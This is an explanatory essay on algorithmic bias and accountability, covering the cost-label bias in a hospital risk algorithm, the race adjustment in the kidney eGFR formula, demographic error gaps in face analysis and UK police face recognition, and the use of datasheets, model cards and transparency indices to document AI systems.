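New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, asking it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, the company replied that the study had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true but did not answer the complaint. Northpointe had also cited a test that its product passed, but both sides in that dispute accepted new arrests as the outcome to predict, whereas here the use of cost as the outcome was in question.

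UnitedHealth made a better argument when it pointed out that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to show doctors where patients are missing care. A doctor who sees that patient B is as sick as patient A can in principle correct the score, but this happened little if at all. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

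### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, again without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up during the year. The table shows the top 3% of patients under each model, among patients held out of the training data.

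| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all patients' avoidable costs | Share of all patients' active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share of the patients at the top of the list. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital trying to control total spending. But the illness model did almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%) on the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, which are the costs these programmes can prevent.

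The paper's abstract says that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that people turned out to have, which no hospital could know in advance, and it gave no places to sicker white patients below the cut-off. The figure is therefore better read as a measure of the size of the gap than as a forecast of what a new label could achieve.

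The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the inputs and the training method the same, whereas reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare model, changes how much each training record counts.

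The new label may still understate how sick Black patients are, because it counts a chronic illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it. The Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some illnesses undiagnosed, and that models trained on such records reproduce the gap. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme either. Hospitals assume that the sickest people would benefit most.

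In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call the general problem "label choice bias", a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict and what it does predict. They contrast it with the bias of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, which measure the right quantity but do so less accurately in Black patients. A routine accuracy check can expose a faulty oximeter but not a badly chosen label, because it tests the algorithm against that same label. To find a badly chosen label, someone first has to say what the algorithm should predict, which a developer could record alongside the label actually used. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues consider label choice bias by far the more common problem, a judgment based on their work with dozens of organisations rather than on a survey.

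In 2019 the researchers hoped that the manufacturer would build the improvements into a future version. Ziad Obermeyer was less optimistic in his written testimony to a US Senate committee in February 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024). He said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers often sold cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted public insurance programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state what they predict, and to test those algorithms on independent data. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests free.

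### The kidney formula

Removing race made a real difference to a much simpler algorithm. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how quickly the kidneys filter the blood. They cannot easily measure it directly, so laboratories estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. The lower the estimate, known as eGFR, the worse the kidneys are working.

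Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the formula's history in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. A version published in 1999 included race, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. More muscle can raise the level of creatinine in the blood without any change in kidney health, so the formula raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%. Later versions reduced the increase to 16%, or to 8% if the laboratory also measured a second substance, cystatin C.

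In the United States, patients with kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. If two patients have the same age, sex and blood results, the formula gives both the same eGFR before adjusting for race, say 18. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate by 21% to 21.8, so that patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 16.5.

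Critics objected that a yes-or-no entry for race ignores differences in ancestry and social circumstances, and that the adjustment was delaying care for a group with high rates of kidney failure. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended removing race from the formula in 2021. The national transplant network made the race-free formula compulsory for transplant decisions in July 2022.

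That did not help people who had already joined the list late. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to check their lists and backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a page from the federal health agency HRSA. In Obayemi and colleagues' study at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. For another 104, staff could not find the old blood results they needed as proof.

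The effect also appears in a national study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in March 2026 and described by HealthDay. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. According to the American Kidney Fund, this was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. Transplant rates for other patients did not change significantly, according to Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving some people up the list should move others down, but the other candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, and a small loss spread among so many people would be hard to detect.

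### Does removing race make the estimate less accurate?

Some doctors regarded the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, and their argument is worth considering. If, for whatever reason, Black patients do have more creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, a single formula fitted to everybody will make Black patients' kidneys look a little worse than they are and white patients' kidneys a little better. A low estimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations nevertheless called in June 2026 for the race-free formula to be used for decisions about medication too.

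Obayemi and colleagues reject the premise, calling the belief about muscle mass a misconception and the old estimates falsely high. Their study shows how long the adjustment delayed patients, but it does not establish which formula is more accurate, because it compares the results of the two formulas without measuring how well anyone's kidneys worked.

Better measurement may reduce the conflict. The adjustment for race fell from 16% to 8% when laboratories measured cystatin C as well as creatinine. This suggests that adjusting for race partly made up for the shortcomings of creatinine as a test, and that a second blood test could correct some of them without classifying patients by race.

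### The limits of blindness

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF. The kidney formula shows why they might do so. But removing race would not have helped the Black patients whom Impact Pro ranked too low, because Impact Pro had no race variable.

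A stricter form of blindness would also remove every input that carries information about race. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that most data reflect past discrimination to some degree, so a researcher may have to choose between deleting nearly everything and keeping biased data. For Impact Pro, the deletions would have to include past costs and probably many procedures and diagnoses, and the label would still be cost.

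Language models are harder still to make blind to race, because they have no single variable for race that a hospital could delete. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of how language models allocate medical resources, cites earlier work that found race-based reasoning in models' answers to medical questions and demographic bias in GPT-4's clinical recommendations. The study compares a model's judgment in a conversation where it has already made a recommendation with its judgment when asked afresh. A test using single questions would miss any difference between the two.

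Finding the people these algorithms had harmed also required records of race. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the two groups only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. Northwestern likewise started from a list of candidates who had identified as Black. Without that list, it could still have adopted the race-free formula for new patients, but would have had no straightforward way to find the people the old formula had delayed.

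## Face analysis products tested by skin type and sex

A developer can report a product's overall accuracy truthfully and still hide how badly it works for some people. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 faces, 950 from one group and 50 from another, and the product correctly classifies 99% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 65%, or 97.3%. The smaller group makes up 5% of the test set but accounts for almost two-thirds of the errors. With equal numbers of faces from both groups, the same product would score 82%.

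A developer judged by the overall figure also has little reason to improve accuracy for the smaller group. Raising accuracy in the larger group from 99% to 100% would raise the overall figure by 0.95 points. To gain as much from the smaller group, the developer would have to raise accuracy there by 19 points, from 65% to 84%.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They first looked at two photograph collections that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could do well on either while often failing on darker faces.

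Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing parliaments with a high share of women. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and include people who look very different. They labeled each person's sex based on names, titles and appearance.

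| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

Random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 34.7% is not much better. The results for Face++ also show why testing combinations of traits matters. Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, and averaging the results for darker-skinned men and women would have roughly halved the error rate reported for the women. Developers later adopted this kind of testing for model cards, the short documents they publish about a model's performance, and New York City's law on hiring tools requires a version of it.

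The study measured the products' errors but did not establish what caused them. Unbalanced training data is a plausible explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the photographs the companies had used to train their products.

### Retesting the companies

All three companies released new versions in 2018, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM improved least, and its product still misclassified about 17% of this group. Overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points, largely because of the improvement for darker-skinned women.

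Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. Both companies could have read the 2018 study and run similar tests themselves, so the contrast with the three companies it had named suggests that being named in public prompted those three to improve their products.

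The evidence for this is only suggestive. The first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so they may have improved more on that test than elsewhere. Still, the change was so fast that it is hard to argue the technology made the original errors unavoidable.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

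Guessing a stranger's sex is a different task from recognising a particular person, which is what police forces and border agencies want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world. In its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, NIST complains that coverage of the subject often confuses the two tasks.

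Recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats two photographs as a match if their score reaches it. A match between photographs of different people is called a false match.

Suppose the developer trained the software mostly on faces from group A. The software separates those faces well, but it tends to give two strangers from group B a higher similarity score than two strangers from group A. With a threshold of 80 for both groups, one in every 10,000 pairs of strangers from group A might count as a match, compared with ten in every 10,000 from group B. The false match rate would then be ten times as high in group B.

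Searching a large database multiplies these small risks. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for two women and 1 in 10 million for two men, and the software never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database compares her with 20,000 other women, and the probability of at least one false match is about 18%. For a man it is 0.8%, even though the database contains four times as many men.

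NIST recommends a single threshold, high enough to limit false positives in the group that has the most. Everyone else then gets an even lower false positive rate, but the operator misses more genuine matches. Operators could in principle set a separate threshold for each group, but according to NIST, a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. One that could would have to guess the person's race and sex first, and it would treat people differently because of a protected attribute. Courts would face the same difficulty if they used separate cut-offs for risk scores.

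### What the US government's tests show

NIST announced in 2019 that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested performed differently for different groups. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, emphasised the agency's finding that the most accurate algorithms for identifying people had "undetectable" differences. The two findings are compatible because the second applies only to the most accurate algorithms.

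NIST's more recent summary is less reassuring than the think tank's. It describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their error rates generally still differ between groups. With some exceptions, false positives are more common for African and Asian faces, women, the old and the very young. Rates of missed matches differ much less.

In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's results, Grother (2026) gave an extreme example from a 2023 algorithm. At the same threshold, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

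In NIST's search tests, one algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, while for another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The test database contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more opportunities for a false match but explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

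Most of these gaps appear even with high-quality portraits, so bad photography can't explain them. Bad photography does affect missed matches, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists too little light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person as examples. NIST attributes the gaps in false positives to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who do not train their algorithms to equalise the rates. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

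### The British police database

British police use face recognition to compare images from sources such as CCTV and phones with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. In December 2025 the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, published the results of a test of the algorithm that the German company Cognitec supplies for these searches.

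For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. It used an algorithm to search for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The database included the volunteer in some searches but not in others. The table shows how often the algorithm found volunteers who were in the database, and how often it returned somebody else when they were not.

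| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

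At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women (0.1%). The exact ratio is unreliable because the test produced so few false positives for white women, but the gap is real. Black men had a rate of only 0.4%, so the average for all Black people obscures how high the rate was for Black women, much as it did with Face++.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the algorithm then missed 8% of the people who were in the database. These misses were also unequal. The algorithm found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83%. As with the hiring model, somebody has to decide how many misses to accept to prevent one false positive, which here can make an innocent person a suspect.

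A false positive puts people whose custody photographs are in the database at risk. The algorithm usually confuses people of the same ethnicity and sex, so the number of people wrongly returned also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the searches had the same ethnic and sex mix as recent arrests. Among the groups tested, white men made up 69% of arrests but would be 29% of the wrong top candidates, while Black women made up 1% of arrests but would be 9% of the wrong top candidates.

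### How the police responded

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

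That drop hindered investigators, but it does not show how many useful leads they lost, because it includes wrong suggestions as well as correct ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct matches in every 100. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Blurred CCTV stills would probably score lower and lose more correct matches. To judge the decision, the police would need to know how many of the lost suggestions had identified the right person. The Home Office and the council refused to disclose which threshold was in use.

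The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In a joint statement through their association, the APCC, several elected officials who oversee police forces criticised the "in-built bias".

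The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports more cautiously that the replacement has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups, so the choice of setting still matters. A finding of "no significant bias" can also mean that the test was too small to detect any. With the old algorithm at a setting of 0.85, the laboratory could not establish that the differences were statistically significant, although Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white people had no false positives.

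Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grother says software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, although people may be better at ruling out a match by spotting a small feature in only one photograph. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a search result was a lead rather than evidence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

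### Would better accuracy make surveillance worse?

Some opponents of face recognition object to making it work equally well for everybody. A government that can recognise every face reliably can follow anyone, and the people it follows most will probably be those the police already watch most closely. On this view, an audit that prompts a company to fix its product's errors on Black women's faces helps the company sell a more powerful surveillance tool.

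Leaving the errors in place gives people little protection, although the objection is right that making error rates fairer can make surveillance more effective. Police forces and shops have used the technology despite its faults, and a false match directs their attention to the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

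Evidence of unequal errors can also help people who want less surveillance. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched one of them, an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, partly citing higher false positive rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

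An accuracy audit cannot establish whether face recognition should be used in the first place. Railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial of live face recognition, which checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false match in half a million scans is an excellent result for accuracy, but whether the scanning was justified depends on what the police gained and how much privacy travellers should have to give up.

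An audit of the algorithm also cannot settle who belongs in the database. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and even a perfect algorithm would still search them. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

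## Datasheets and model cards: writing down what a system assumes

The Home Office refused to disclose which threshold British police used for face recognition, and developers have sold hospitals cost predictions labelled "health needs". In both cases people inside the organisation knew a fact that outsiders needed to judge the system. Under two proposals from 2018, developers would publish such facts in a standard form, using a datasheet for the data and a model card for the finished model. Both document a system's assumptions by recording what its makers chose, for whom they tested it and where they know it fails.

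### Datasheets

An electronic component such as a capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. Their questions follow the life of a dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should and should not be used for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it.

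"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, released in 2007. Its creators, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work. The people in it are 77.5% male and 83.5% White, and only 1.57% are aged 20 or under. A company that tested a product on these photographs could truthfully say that it had followed the data, but the datasheet shows how few of the faces belonged to women, young people or people who aren't White.

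The answers about collection help explain the imbalance. The creators took the photographs from news articles, so the collection has few pictures of people who rarely appear in the news. A program then located the faces, and the team removed its false detections by hand. Any face the program missed was left out, and the datasheet doesn't record how many it missed or whose they were.

The datasheet also explains that the name labels came from the captions, and that the figures for race, sex and age came from a separate 2014 study in which three crowd workers judged each photograph. Those figures therefore record strangers' impressions rather than what the people in the photographs would say about themselves. Users had no such figures for the first seven years after the release. Gebru and colleagues could only answer "Unknown" to the questions of whether anyone had reviewed the project's ethics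 or notified the people in the photographs.

Datasheets are meant to help dataset creators as well as inform users. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, so they oppose generating datasheets automatically. They tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section. They therefore spread those questions through the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no answer.

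### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany trained models. The table lists the document's sections, with the two on data combined.

| Section | What the developer records | What a claim of neutrality leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version this is | Whether an old test result applies to the version on sale |
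| Intended use | Purposes, users and unsuitable uses | The setting in which the claim is supposed to hold |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that might affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | The groups nobody tested |
| Metrics | Error measures and decision thresholds, with reasons | Which mistakes the developer chose to accept |
| Evaluation and training data | Where the examples came from and why the developer chose them | Whose records "the data" are |
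| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Errors that an average hides |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them | Who pays for a mistake |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups and tests still to do | Known weaknesses |

The section on factors prompts a developer to list everything that might plausibly affect performance, then to list what the tests covered and explain any difference. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They listed skin type as relevant but could not test it, because the photographs had labels only for sex and age. The card presents the lack of data on race and skin type as a gap in the testing, whereas a company that claims its system is neutral because it ignores race might have presented it as a virtue.

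In the sample card's results, the model's smile detections were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed more of men's smiles than of women's. Based on these results, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the model might suit an app that picks out happy moments, where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence.

Model cards are meant to report results for combinations of groups because of cases like a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the court decided that it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. A card that reports results by sex and by race only separately could hide poor results for Black women in the same way.

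The second sample card from Mitchell and colleagues compares two versions of Perspective API, a program that scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly. The card recorded a fault that users had already noticed. They think a card written at launch might have revealed it earlier, which is plausible, but the example doesn't test this.

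### A card for a model that predicts medical cost

A datasheet describes the label, but neither datasheets nor model cards have a line for explaining why the label is a good substitute for what users care about. The smile detector's card comes close, since it states that the people who labelled the photographs went by physical appearance and warns against using the model to detect emotions. The hospital algorithm that used cost to stand for illness shows why this explanation deserves its own lines. Below is a card that the developer of a similar, imaginary model might have written before selling it.

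| | |
|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Helping hospitals choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. Not for setting insurance premiums. |
| **Inputs** | One year of insurance claims: age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. No race. |
| **Label** | Total cost of the patient's care in the following year. |
| **What the label stands for** | How much care the patient will need. |
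| **Why we think it does** | Sicker patients usually receive more treatment, and insurers record every payment. We have not compared cost with measured health. |
| **Who would be harmed if it does not** | Patients who get less care than others with the same illnesses, for example because they live far from a clinic or lose pay when they see a doctor. Their scores would be too low. |
| **Threshold** | The top 3% of scores, to match the number of places. |
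| **Tests by group** | Predicted against actual cost, by race and sex: similar accuracy. Illness among patients with the same score: not tested. |
| **Known failures** | Claims do not show illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. |

A hospital manager could find the problem here without seeing any code. The label is supposed to stand for need, but the developer tested the model only on cost. The line about harm shows which patients to look at, and a hospital with its own medical records could run the missing test by comparing how ill patients of different races are at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in the real algorithm this way.

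The card still depends on somebody thinking of the patients who could be harmed. A team whose members have never lost pay to see a doctor might leave that line blank, or write that nobody would be harmed.

### Statements of position

Some researchers try to deal with this by writing a positionality statement, a practice from the social sciences in which they set out the background, funding and beliefs that may have influenced their work. The team behind the imaginary cost model might write that its members are engineers and actuaries with good health insurance, that an insurer paid for the project, and that they assumed a programme could save money and help the sickest patients at the same time. Part of this is already in a datasheet, which covers who created the data, for whom and with whose money.

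The case for such statements is that people's experience affects what they notice and how they label it. The workers who labelled comments for Perspective API had to decide whether a comment would make a reader leave the discussion. A comment that drives one reader away may be ordinary banter to another, so the labels depend partly on who the workers were. Gebru and colleagues mention Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's suggestion that creators of language datasets record the labellers' native language or socio-economic status.

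There are also good objections to such disclosures. A reader who knows that an author is an engineer, or a Catholic, still can't tell whether this affected the results, or in which direction. Admitting to a possible bias is also easier than testing for one. Disclosure may encourage readers to judge the author instead of the evidence, and a researcher who feels obliged to disclose a disability or sexual orientation may suffer for it.

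These objections apply mainly to autobiographical statements. "We assumed that cost tracks need" is also a statement of position, but anyone with the right records can check it. Information about funders and labellers falls in between, since it gives an auditor a reason to examine a particular choice but doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

Researchers do not often volunteer this kind of assumption. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorted the limitations that language technology researchers reported in their own work and found that 2.82% were risks of bias and unfairness. In one admirably specific example, a team used a speech model built on standard pronunciation and noted that this might disadvantage people who pronounce words differently. Many papers in the field have little to do with differences between groups, so the low share doesn't prove evasion.

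### Records made during development

A company can also keep records while it is building a model, when changes are cheaper. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an internal audit with five stages, each of which produces documents for a final report. For the cost model, it might go like this:

- Scoping: the auditors write down what the programme is for and whom it could harm.
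- Mapping: they list the people who build, use or depend on the model, including patients whom it would rank too low.
- Collecting artefacts: they gather the project's documents, such as the datasheet and the model card.
- Testing: they look for failures, for instance by comparing illness at equal scores.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and record what it must fix before launch.

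Internal auditors can see things that outsiders usually cannot, such as the training photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru were unable to examine. They can also raise a problem before anyone buys the product.

But the company employs the auditors and decides whether to publish what they write. If the auditors record that nobody has compared illness at equal scores and the managers launch anyway, the file shows that the managers knew. A court would find that file useful, which gives a cautious company a reason not to create it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can also expose an organisation to legal risk.

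### How developers fill in the cards

Most evidence about model cards comes from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that 66.4% of the site's 3 million public models had a card in September 2026. In 2022 fewer than half had one. They checked only that a card existed, and many cards are brief. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) put the median length at 238 words.

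The sections of a model card that would reveal bias are often missing. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards from 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. Developers who reported results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, so readers could not see how well the model worked for any particular group.

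More recent figures vary with the method. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.74% of them and safety risk assessments for 9.76%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of 100 cards covered bias and fairness, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture. Dataset documentation looks worse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards in which 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

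Software can fill some of the gaps. Few cards in Liang and colleagues' sample had a section on environmental impact, and 85% of those that did had apparently got it from a model-building tool that inserts the text automatically. But such tools need source material. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model left considerably more sections empty when it did not have access to the research paper about the model it was describing. Software also cannot do the reflecting that Gebru and colleagues wanted from the people who make the data.

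There is little evidence on whether writing a card changes what developers build. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared them with 92 similar models. Weekly downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately, which gives developers an incentive to write cards, but the experiment did not measure whether developers then built fairer models.

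### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

There is better evidence that outside pressure can change what large companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 indicators. These include where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used and whether outsiders could repeat its tests. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Fourteen did, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

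The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points from 2024, and Mistral's fell 37. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

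The fall is partly due to a harder test. The researchers added indicators and new companies, and Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says they made several existing indicators harder to meet. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. A high score does not guarantee fair treatment, since a company earns points for disclosing its tests whether or not its model does well on them.

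Some of the missing information may be going privately to governments or business partners. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly focused on private disclosure. Patients and journalists cannot use documents disclosed this way, though regulators may be able to. Some government efforts go in the other direction, such as the Dutch public register of algorithms and American agencies' requests for model cards from chatbot suppliers.

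### Whom the documents protect

Critics of documentation fear that developers will treat it as a formality, filling in the form, adding a disclaimer and pointing to it when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a model card is only as useful and accurate as its creator is honest, and they recommended outside audits as well.

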